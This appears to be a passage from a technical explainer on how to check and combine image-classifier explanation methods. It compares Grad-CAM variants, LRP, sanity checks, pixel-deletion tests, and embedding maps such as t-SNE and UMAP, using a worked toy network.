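In the toy network, the horse logit contains the mean of the four activations in channel A, so the gradient for each is 1/4 and the channel's weight is 0.25. Channel B counts twice as much, so its weight is 0.5. Channel C has a weight of 0. For the tagged photograph, the map is 0.25 × 4 = 1 at the top left and 0.5 × 8 = 4 at the bottom right:

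```
1  0
0  4
```

The tool then enlarges this grid into a heatmap, which is brightest over the tag. Occlusion confirms the result, because covering the tag lowers the horse logit by exactly 4 points, enough to change the label.

The match is exact because the toy logit is a weighted sum of channel averages. On networks whose logits are computed this way, Grad-CAM gives the same map as the older class activation mapping, apart from a constant factor. Class activation mapping works only on these networks, while Grad-CAM also works on networks that flatten the last block and pass it through more layers, and on networks that generate captions or answer questions about an image.

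A method that runs on a network may still produce a bad map. Suppose a network flattens the 2×2 output of its last block and gives channel A a weight of 1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If A is 4 at the top left, that position adds 4 to the logit. But Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0, so channel A contributes nothing to the map. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the average, and correctly gives 4 at the top left.

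With global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position of a channel, so Grad-CAM and its element-wise variant should agree. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) found almost identical scores for them on ImageNet. They also tested face recognition networks, which flatten the last block. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how often the network could still match two faces. On a 101-layer network comparing frontal and side views, average accuracy during the removal was 74.9% with Grad-CAM's ranking and 59.3% with the element-wise variant's. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the removed pixels mattered more.

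The same weakness may explain a result from biology, since the network involved also flattens its last block. In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM with five variants on a small network that counts bacterial colonies. Judging by eye, they found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the colonies less than the variants' did.

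### Why a coarse map can point to the wrong pixels

A ResNet's last convolutional block usually outputs a 7×7 grid for a 224×224 photograph, so a tool has to enlarge a heatmap from that block 32 times in each dimension to cover the photograph. This assumes that each position in the grid depends mainly on the pixels beneath it.

Zhang and Günther tested this assumption with a method they call FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation). They changed an image's pixels in small steps to push all activations at one position towards zero, then looked at which pixels had changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some positions in a 101-layer ResNet depended on a small area such as an ear, but others depended on much of the body and background. In a 34-layer face recognition network, most positions depended on a fairly fixed local area, but in networks with 50 and 101 layers, positions in the top row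 depended on the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM heatmap for one of the deeper networks could therefore highlight the forehead when the evidence came from lower down.

The conclusion that methods of this type are unreliable goes further than the evidence supports. The demonstration uses only a few example images, and the search may change whichever pixels alter the activations most efficiently, not necessarily those that produced them originally. But the assumption is doubtful in any deep network, because the regions that deep positions draw on are large and overlap. A tool can check a particular heatmap by covering the highlighted pixels and recomputing the logit. If the logit barely changes, the evidence may lie elsewhere in the image.

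FAME can also explain a class logit directly, by changing the image to lower the logit and recording which pixels changed. On ImageNet, removing the 10% of pixels that FAME ranked highest hurt the networks' predictions more than removing Grad-CAM's top 10% (a score of 0.43 against 0.27). At 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead. FAME takes 500 gradient steps per image by default, so it's too slow to produce the first heatmap a tool shows for a photograph.

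### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing the share of each unit among the units that feed into it. A common version, the γ-rule, gives a lower unit j the share

Rⱼ = sum over upper units k of [aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) ÷ total of this expression over all inputs to k] × Rₖ

where aⱼ is the lower unit's activation, wⱼₖ is the weight between the units, and Rₖ is the upper unit's share. The term wⱼₖ⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so a higher γ favours positive contributions.

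For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −2 outputs 6 − 2 = 4. If its share is also 4, γ = 0 divides it into 6 and −2. With γ = 1, the two expressions are 12 and −2, which total 10, so the shares are 4.8 and −0.8. As γ grows, the shares approach 4 and 0. They always total 4, but the heatmap changes with γ.

Different layers work best with different LRP rules. Zennit, the PyTorch library that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) describe in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, handles this with composites, which assign a rule to each module according to its type, name or position. One ready-made composite uses the γ-rule, which favors positive contributions, for most convolutional layers. It uses a rule without that preference for fully connected layers, and a third rule for the first convolution that accounts for the range of possible pixel values. Zennit attaches the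 rules with hooks, so an ordinary backward pass returns LRP scores instead of gradients.

LRP can give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a convolution computes 3a₁ − a₂, and the batch normalisation after it multiplies the result by −1 and adds 3. If both inputs are 1, the convolution gives 2 and the output is 1. Under LRP's γ rule with a very large γ, only positive contributions count. In the batch normalisation, the convolution's result contributes −2 and the added constant contributes 3, so the constant gets all the relevance and both inputs get 0. Merging the two steps into one layer gives −3a₁ + a₂ + 3. Now a₂ contributes 1 and the constant contributes 3, so a₂ gets a quarter of the relevance. Ordinary gradients are the same for both versions.

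The usual solution is to merge each batch normalisation into the neighbouring convolution before applying LRP. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the new weights and constant for a normalisation that follows a convolution:

new weights = s × old weights

new constant = s × (old constant − mean) + offset

Here s is the normalisation's learned scale divided by the standard deviation. The merged layer gives the same output as the original two.

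Zennit makes such changes with code called a canonizer, which restores the original network afterwards. ResNets need another canonizer to handle the plain "+" in their skip connections. It splits each block into separate modules so that every step can have its own rule. DenseNets, which pass each block's output to many later blocks, are harder still because their normalisation comes before a ReLU. Pahde and colleagues first swap the two steps, using a ReLU with an adjusted threshold, and then merge the normalisation into the next convolution.

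In tests on VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet models, rewriting the networks generally improved LRP's heatmaps, although the benefit depended on which quality was measured. A tool can compare the logits before and after a rewrite to confirm that the network's outputs haven't changed, but this doesn't test whether the chosen LRP rules are good. A new type of block may also need a new canonizer, the code that does the rewriting.

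The main reward for this work is speed. On a ResNet-50, Samek and colleagues produced 188.7 LRP explanations per second, compared with 8.7 for integrated gradients and 4.0 for occlusion. This makes LRP attractive for explaining a whole dataset, for example to cluster the heatmaps.

| Method | What it needs from the network | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The output | Patch size and what to cover the patch with |
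| Plain gradient | Gradients for the pixels | Nothing |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients for the pixels | Baseline and number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | A layer with a grid, and gradients for that layer | Layer |
| LRP | A suitable rule for every layer, often after rewriting the network | Rules and their settings |

### Do good results on one architecture carry over?

A method may run on a new network but explain it badly. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven types of transformer, using the same data and settings. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the architecture. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ located objects well on the convolutional network and most of the transformers, but poorly on those that use linear attention, which needs less computation. On transformers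 in which every patch can attend to every other, small changes to the image altered these two methods' heatmaps a lot. Two methods designed for transformers ran on only one of the seven transformer types.

The study included only one convolutional network, so it can't show how well rankings transfer from, say, a ResNet to a U-Net. Still, it gives the tool's developer good reason not to rely on rankings published for a different type of network, and to have the tool check its heatmaps on the model it is examining.

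### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

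Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. Such a heatmap would neatly outline the animal in an image for almost any network, so a person might find it convincing even if the network were untrained.

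Integrated gradients had a mixed result. A person could still see the outline of a bird in its maps after the team randomised several blocks. The maps stayed similar to the originals when the team ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The choice of measure mattered for Grad-CAM too. On the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's maps stayed as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

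Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. Part of their argument concerns the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2 × covariance of the two maps + c) ÷ (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + c)

where c is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of pure noise have a covariance of 0, so this factor is close to 0 and the maps count as very different. A method that produced nothing but noise would therefore get an excellent score.

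They also show that randomising weights leaves part of a network's behaviour intact. Suppose channel C in the toy network is 0 everywhere, and the final weights change from 1, 2 and 0 to 2, −1 and 0.5. Grad-CAM's map changes from 1 to 2 at the top left and from 4 to 0 at the bottom right. The other two positions stay at 0 whatever the weights are, because no channel is active there. A correct explanation has to keep this similarity. In ResNets, skip connections also carry activations past the randomised layer. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated.

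Binder's team found that Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly on the randomisation test. When the team blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output, however, both methods did clearly better than plain and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in defending it, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on which method anyone prefers.

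Researchers still use the test, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a version that omits the structural similarity index because of this criticism. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports results for a network that identifies crop diseases. After the network's final classifier was randomised, the correlation between old and new heatmaps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the last feature block was also randomised, and it fell to about 0.3 only after the randomisation reached earlier blocks. Much of SmoothGrad's heatmap therefore came from the image's basic structure and not from what the classifier had learned.

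The test is best at identifying methods that hardly respond to the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. Passing may not even be necessary if the random weights haven't changed the network's behaviour much, so a tool should also report how much the logits changed.

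### Insertion and deletion

A more direct check is to remove pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and see how quickly the output falls. In this deletion test, researchers plot the output against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve, and a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

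Of the toy network's two regions, Grad-CAM ranks the tag above the animal. Deleting the tag first takes the horse logit from 5 to 1 to 0, for an average of 2, while deleting the animal first gives 5, 4 and 0, for an average of 3. Inserting the tag first gives 0, 4 and 5, for an average of 3, while inserting the animal first gives 0, 1 and 5, for an average of 2. Both tests give the better score to Grad-CAM's ranking, which is the correct one.

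Checking a heatmap by removing pixels is less straightforward on real networks because the removal creates unusual images. Samek and colleagues found that removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first and then level off. In one photograph of a dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the score, yet the image looked almost intact to a person. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, much as an attacker would, but not everything that made the network recognise a dog.

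### What counts as a removed pixel?

To delete a pixel, a tool must replace it with something, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred copy. This replacement is called a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 baselines. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the baseline, so someone could make a favourite method look good by choosing a baseline that suits it.

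The problem exists even for a model that is a weighted sum of pixels. Take two pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 1 and 2. Setting each to zero lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.4 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so the second pixel matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a zero baseline favours methods such as occlusion and integrated gradients, while added noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Both groups are correct, but the first measures how much a pixel contributes to the output and the second measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel.

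Insertion gave a much more stable ranking because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training images. This is worrying because it means the test mostly measured how quickly a method could make a strange image more normal. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

A good baseline should remove information and keep the image familiar to the network, and none of the standard baselines did both well. The network confidently named a class for most images made entirely of baseline, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network. Filling the gap with a realistic image generator can hide what the network relies on. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, for example, the generator may replace the snow with more snow.

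Picard's team instead used MACO, the feature visualisation method, to search for an image that brings the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better compromise than the standard baselines. A general tool that includes feature visualisation already has most of the code for this, although the search may not find the best image.

### Optimising the scores directly

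Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce heatmaps with good insertion and deletion scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches this network to it, using the classifier's activations to rank the pixels. During training, Ra-NEM keeps only the k highest-ranked pixels, where k is chosen at random, and replaces the rest. It then adjusts the ranking network to make the classifier's original answer as probable as possible.

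The team tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four classifiers, and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area to get one score. RISE, in the table below, is an occlusion method that covers many random combinations of regions and averages the results.

| Method | Average score | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.013 |
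| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Ra-NEM was best on three of the classifiers, including a vision transformer, but came fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE. It also needs training for each classifier, for which the team used 10,000 images. It passed a version of the randomisation test.

Ra-NEM is designed to achieve high insertion and deletion scores, so those scores aren't an independent check on it. It also changed a ResNet-50's label after removing less of the image than RISE did (16.8% on average, compared with 24.2%), but that measure is still based on removing pixels. Møller and colleagues found that Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients ranked in the same order with three different replacements for the removed pixels. This doesn't contradict Picard's result, because three methods with widely separated scores can easily keep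 their order even when 15 methods don't.

### Localisation and agreement

Many studies check whether a heatmap highlights the labelled object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the object, and the result is the fraction of heatmaps that score a hit. Another measure, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the heatmap and the object by the total area they cover together.

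These measures assume that the network uses the object. The pointing game counts the correct heatmap for the tagged horse as a miss because its peak is on the tag, but would count a misleading heatmap that outlined the horse as a hit. In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad pointed to diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did, even though it partly failed the randomisation check. When Nishankar and colleagues replaced the usual boxes around objects with exact outlines, much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage disappeared, because a large blob easily lands inside a large box.

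A heatmap can locate objects well without explaining the network's decision. In the bacterial colony study, the heatmaps that matched the colonies best came from Eigen-CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the activations and doesn't use the class score. Its map would be the same whether the network predicted "one colony" or "six colonies".

A tool could also compare several methods and treat agreement as a good sign, but this works only if the methods can fail in different ways. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the same layer and enlarge the map in the same way, so both will mislead if that layer's positions don't match the pixels beneath them. Occlusion changes the photograph itself and doesn't depend on the layer, so its agreement with Grad-CAM is stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because the patch may add features that the network responds to.

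### Choosing a default

For a general tool, HiResCAM followed by a small occlusion test is a sensible default. HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM on networks with global average pooling and avoids the averaging error on networks that flatten the last block. It needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no special rules for each layer. With the functions of the adapter described earlier, the procedure is short:

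```
explain(image, class):
    layer = default_layer()
    A = read(image, layer)
    G = gradient(image, class, layer)
    map = ReLU(sum over channels of G × A)
    enlarge map to the size of the image
    top = the region where map is highest
    other = a random region of the same size
    for each fill in (grey, blur):
        cover top with fill, run, and record the change in the logit
        cover other with fill, run, and record the change in the logit
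    return the map and the four changes
```

The tool covers a random region as a baseline for how much the logit falls when any part of the image is hidden. If covering the highlighted region doesn't lower the logit more than covering the random one, or if the result depends heavily on the fill, the tool should warn the user and run a full occlusion map. For a model with no accessible layers, it would start with occlusion. Integrated gradients is useful for finer detail, and LRP is useful for explaining thousands of images on a supported network.

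## What can a map of embeddings show, and what does it distort?

A heatmap explains only one photograph, so a developer who sees it highlight a text tag will want to know whether the network treats other photographs the same way. Embedding methods address that question, but drawing a map of embeddings loses information twice. The tool first reduces each image's block of activations to a list of numbers, then plots each list as a point in two dimensions.

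### From a block to one list per image

Suppose the same tag appears at the bottom right of one photograph and at the top left of another. Channel B of the toy network is then 8 at a different position for each photograph. If the tool compares the blocks cell by cell, the distance between the photographs in this channel is √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3. If it averages over positions first, both have a mean of 2 and the distance is 0.

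A channel can be pooled into one number in several ways, including its mean, its maximum and its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). A channel that is 8 at one position and 0 at three others has the same mean as a channel that is 2 at all four, but their maxima are 8 and 2, and their L2 norms are 8 and 4. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) describe a tool that maps activations layer by layer, for which they tried several of these summaries. When they compared images cell by cell, two images of the same class were hardly more alike than two images of different classes, but the difference was clear when they used one number per channel. They thought the L2 norm gave the best maps.

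ChannelExplorer computes its summaries before the ReLU, which is risky because the L2 norm gives an edge filter's −570 the same weight as 570, even though the ReLU will turn the −570 into 0. A general tool should pool after the ReLU. The mean is the natural choice for a network that ends in global average pooling, because the final layer receives those means. But if the network flattens its last block instead, the mean discards positional information that the classifier may use.

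### Principal component analysis

In a hypothetical set of four horse photographs, some with a tag and some without, channel C averages 0 in the dark photographs and 10 in the bright ones.

| Photograph | Embedding (A, B, C) | Horse logit |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged, dark | (1, 2, 0) | 5 |
| Tagged, bright | (1, 2, 10) | 5 |
| Untagged, dark | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Untagged, bright | (4, 0, 10) | 4 |

Two photographs that differ only in brightness lie 10 apart. A tagged and an untagged photograph of equal brightness lie √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 apart.

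Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average embedding and finds the direction along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for the most remaining variance. The map plots each image's position along these two directions. Here the first direction is brightness, which accounts for 88% of the variance, and the second is the difference between tagged and untagged horses. The four points form a rectangle 10 long and 3.6 high, so a viewer sees a dark group and a bright group. But channel C has a weight of 0 in the horse logit, so brightness, the most obvious pattern on the map, doesn't affect the network's output.

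The grouping also depends on the scale of the channels. If the tool divides each channel by its standard deviation, the brightness gap shrinks to 2 and the tag gap becomes 2.8, so the map groups by tag instead. Standardising isn't always better, because it also magnifies channels that barely vary and contain mostly noise. Mapping each channel's contribution to the logit would remove brightness altogether.

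Flattening points onto a plane with PCA never moves them further apart. Images that are far apart on the map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, measured on the same scale, but images that overlap on the map may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

The share of variance that the map retains shows how serious this could be. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of mapping methods by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), reports that two principal components kept 49.1% of the variance for a set of mouse brain cells but only 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia text, which looked blurred on the PCA map.

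### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on most distances and tries to keep neighbours together. For each image i, it turns the distances d in the full space into shares that add up to 1:

share of j for i = exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ sum over all other images k of exp(−dᵢₖ² ÷ 2σᵢ²)

A close neighbour gets a large share and a distant image gets almost none. The user sets the perplexity, roughly how many neighbours each image should have, and the program adjusts the width σᵢ separately for each image to match it. It then averages the shares in both directions and rescales them to get one value pᵢⱼ for each pair.

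On the map, the program computes a similar value from the positions of the points:

qᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + map distance²), divided by the total of this expression over all pairs

It moves the points by gradient descent to reduce

mismatch = sum over pairs of pᵢⱼ × log(pᵢⱼ ÷ qᵢⱼ)

Suppose there were 100 slightly different photographs of each of the four kinds of horse. With a perplexity of 30, each image has enough neighbours of its own kind, so the map would probably show four islands. With a perplexity of 150, its neighbours must also include images of another kind. The closest of these have the same brightness, so the islands would tend to join in pairs, dark with dark and bright with bright.

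UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works similarly. It links each image to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes other points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is that UMAP pulls harder, which makes its clusters tighter. Its most important setting is the number of neighbours, and another sets how closely points can pack together. De Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several values for the number of neighbours or the perplexity, but leaving the optimiser's settings at their defaults.

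| Method | What it tries to keep | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as possible | Scaling of channels, which components to plot |
| t-SNE | Each image's near neighbours | Perplexity, starting positions |
| UMAP | Each image's near neighbours | Number of neighbours, minimum distance, starting positions |

### Why cluster sizes and gaps mislead

If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, t-SNE gives its images a σ ten times as large. Their shares are then the same, so the two clusters look about equally big on the map. *t-viSNE* (2020) shows this with three artificial clusters of different spread, which differ obviously on a PCA map but look roughly the same size on a t-SNE map.

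Gaps between clusters are unreliable because the shares of distant images are all close to zero. With σ = 1, an image at distance 10 has a weight of e⁻⁵⁰ before normalising, and one at distance 20 has e⁻²⁰⁰. Both are negligible beside a near neighbour's weight, so minimising the mismatch does almost nothing to place the second image further away than the first on the map. In the example with four islands, the brightness gap is nearly three times the tag gap, but a t-SNE map wouldn't reliably show this.

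Clusters can also look better separated on the map than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) starts from the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged. If an image has two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and σ = 1, the weights are e⁻⁰·⁵ and e⁻², which give shares of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances moves the neighbours to 10.05 and 10.20, almost equally far away, but the shares are still 0.82 and 0.18 because both weights have shrunk by the same factor.

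It follows that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could also have come from data with hardly any clusters. Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score. If a is an image's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, then

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and about 0 when there is no gap between them. For any dataset with a positive average score, there is provably another dataset with exactly the same t-SNE maps and a score as close to 0 as one likes. One such dataset, built to match data from 2,638 blood cells, produced a map almost indistinguishable from the original's.

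t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, it can't place one point further from the rest than about 3.3 times their overall width, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the width. On 5,050 financial accounts, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent accounts in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. A developer looking for corrupted or mislabelled photographs could therefore miss them on a t-SNE map.

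One extra point can also hide real clusters. The team sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. A tool that plots the average embedding as a reference mark could hide clusters in this way by accident. UMAP was less affected by one added point, but it also produced very different maps from nearly identical data.

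These proofs and attacks show what can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary photographs. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE separates clusters that are roughly round and far apart in the original embedding space. t-SNE also ignores any constant added to all squared distances, which may even be useful because noise spread over many channels adds roughly such a constant. A cluster on the map is still a good reason to look at the photographs in it.

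### How large is the distortion in practice?

De Bodt and colleagues tested maps of four datasets of text, cells and human genes. They measured the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that stay among its ten nearest on the map, and the correlation between distances in the full space and on the map. t-SNE kept neighbours best. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all distances, had the highest correlations. On the genetic data, people with ancestry from two continents could appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two. By analogy, a photograph that the network places between "horse" and "car" could appear inside either group on the map.

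None of those datasets consisted of images, but *EmbedOR* (2025) tested handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. UMAP and t-SNE moved some close neighbours far apart, and UMAP did so drastically. EmbedOR's own mapping method kept such pairs closest, partly because the test used EmbedOR's definition of "close".

An average can hide the places where a map is worst. *FADEx* (2026) describes a score for each point that is below 1 where the map shrinks its neighbourhood and above 1 where it stretches it. For UMAP maps, the score correlated at 0.7 or more with a simpler measure on five of seven datasets. That simpler measure is

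distortion = average distance to nearby points on the map ÷ average distance to nearby points in the full space

A tool could compute this ratio for every image, divide it by its typical value to remove the map's arbitrary scale, and colour each point by the result.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpreted distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances. A caption in ChannelExplorer describes UMAP and t-SNE as preserving global distances between classes and PCA as focusing on local structure, but these descriptions are reversed. De Bodt and colleagues suggest removing the numbers from the axes so that readers don't try to measure distances on such maps.

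Newer methods reduce some of the distortion. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends densMAP and UMATO for preserving distances and the density of clusters. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes mapping each cluster separately before arranging the clusters together. No flat map can preserve everything in the embeddings, so a tool needs other ways to check a pattern seen in the map.

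### Checking a pattern without the map

The simplest check is to find an image's nearest neighbours in the full embedding space and show the photographs. If a cluster on the map is real, most of its images' nearest neighbours in the full space should also belong to it. The tool can also report the share of these neighbours that are still neighbours on the map. With 1,000 images and ten neighbours each, a random map would keep about 1%.

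ChannelExplorer clusters the pooled activations in the full space and draws the cluster boundaries on the map. In one example, a point lay far from the rest of its class on the map but was in the same cluster as them in the full space. In another, photographs of bison formed two groups, one with cold surroundings and one with hot. This shows only that the layer represents the surroundings, as the toy network represents brightness, though it could be a clue to a shortcut like the snow behind wolves.

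A linear probe is a more sensitive test of what a layer represents. The tool trains a small classifier to predict some property from the embedding, without changing the network:

probability of the property = σ(w₁ × channel 1 + w₂ × channel 2 + … + constant)

where σ is now the function that turns any number into a probability. A probe for tags in the toy network could use channel B alone and answer "tagged" whenever it exceeds 1. Birchfield's ResNet-18 with a retrained final layer was in effect a linear probe for cats and trucks. A probe can find a property that varies too little to show up on a map, but somebody has to think of the property and label some images.

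The probe's accuracy is meaningful only on images it wasn't trained on, because with 512 channels a linear rule can fit almost any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, for up to 513 images. High accuracy on new images still doesn't mean the network uses the property. In the toy network, a probe could read brightness perfectly from channel C, even though changing that channel has no effect on the output. To test whether the network uses a property, the tool has to change the activations and measure whether the logit changes.

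t-SNE and UMAP can produce different maps from different starting positions, so the tool should run them with several random seeds and check which groups stay together. Absolute positions don't matter, because the whole map can rotate. Many programs now start from a PCA map, which makes repeated runs look alike without making them more accurate, so the tool should also repeat the analysis on different samples of images. A stable pattern can still be false, because t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters regardless of the seed.

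### Following clusters as the distance grows

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids the distortion by looking for clusters in the full space at every scale. The method, Homological Observation of Latent Embeddings, uses a branch of topology called persistent homology. It starts with each image as its own cluster and gradually raises a distance threshold. Whenever two images are closer than the threshold, their clusters merge. Clusters that survive over a wide range of thresholds are more likely to be real. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that this gives essentially the same tree of merges as single-linkage clustering, a standard method.

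In the toy network, tagged and untagged horses of equal brightness merge at a distance of 3.6, and dark and bright horses merge at 10. HOLE normally uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists and not on their lengths. With that measure, the bright pair merges at 0.06, the dark pair at 0.55 and everything at 0.63, so the clusters still follow brightness. Working in the full space avoids the map's errors but doesn't show which differences affect the output.

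To choose a threshold, HOLE compares the clusters with the true class labels:

purity = share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster

homogeneity = share of images that lie in their class's largest cluster

score = 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity

If each of 200 images from ten classes formed its own cluster, purity would be 1 but homogeneity would be 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05. Athreya and Rosen found values close to these in the early layers of a vision transformer. In the last layer, homogeneity rose to 0.87 while purity stayed at 0.96, so most images in each class had clustered together. The main clusters were similar across ten different samples of 200 images.

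Athreya and Rosen also added noise to the photographs. Under the strongest noise, the number of clusters in the last layer rose from 33 to 128, but purity hardly changed, so the classes had split into fragments instead of mixing. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%, but that fall alone doesn't show whether the classes split or mixed. They call the fragmentation an indicator of damage that doesn't need accuracy. But their measure uses class labels, and anyone who has the labels can also compute accuracy. The number of clusters also depends heavily on the number of images, rising from 23 with 250 images to 464 with 2,000.

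Their most striking claim concerns a ResNet-50 whose weights they compressed to 8-bit integers. Accuracy stayed at 89.5%, but they report, judging from diagrams, that the clusters in the last convolutional block degraded. This is hard to explain because they describe the compression as applying to linear layers, and a standard ResNet-50 has only one, the final classifier, which comes after the block they examined. Unless they also compressed the convolutions, the activations in that block should have stayed the same.

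### Comparing networks of different widths

A developer may want to know whether two networks arrange the same images in a similar way. If one has 512 channels and the other 2,048, the tool can't subtract their embeddings. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing how channels vary across images. Let X and Y hold the two sets of embeddings, with a row for each image and a column for each channel, after subtracting each channel's mean. Then

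CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how one channel from the first network varies with one from the second, so the widths needn't match. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either set of embeddings, or multiplying all of it by one number, makes no difference.

Like PCA, CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. A copy of the toy network without channel C computes the same logit as the original for every photograph, but for the four horses above, its CKA with the original is only 169 ÷ (100.8 × 13) ≈ 0.13. A network with only channel C can't distinguish a tagged horse from an untagged one, yet its CKA with the original is 10,000 ÷ (100.8 × 100) ≈ 0.99. Standardising every channel first changes the two values to 0.89 and 0.45, which reverses the order.

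A single unusual image can dominate the CKA score. Suppose two networks have one channel each, and four images give activations of −1, −1, 1 and 1 in the first network and −1, 1, −1 and 1 in the second. Their CKA is 0. Adding a fifth image with an activation of 20 in both networks raises it to 0.98.

Small samples inflate the score as well. Two networks whose embeddings were independent random numbers, with 512 and 2,048 channels, would have a CKA of about 0.89 on 100 images and 0.09 on 10,000. A tool can detect this by shuffling the order of the images for one network and recomputing CKA, because any similarity that remains does not come from the images. It can also recompute the score without the few most extreme images.

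Counting shared nearest neighbours is an alternative that a few extreme images can't dominate. The toy network and its copy without channel C would still look completely different by this measure, because the dark tagged horse's nearest neighbour is the dark untagged horse in the first and the bright tagged horse in the second. To find out whether two networks behave alike, the tool also has to compare their logits.

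## How can the three kinds of method be combined?

A Grad-CAM heatmap of the toy network's tagged horse is brightest at the bottom right, but the evidence there could be the tag, the grass behind it or the colour of the corner. A picture of channel B shows text, but not whether text affected this photograph's label. A map of embeddings groups the four horse photographs mainly by brightness, which doesn't affect the output. Since each method lacks information that another can provide, researchers have tried several ways of combining them.

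### Pictures beside the numbers

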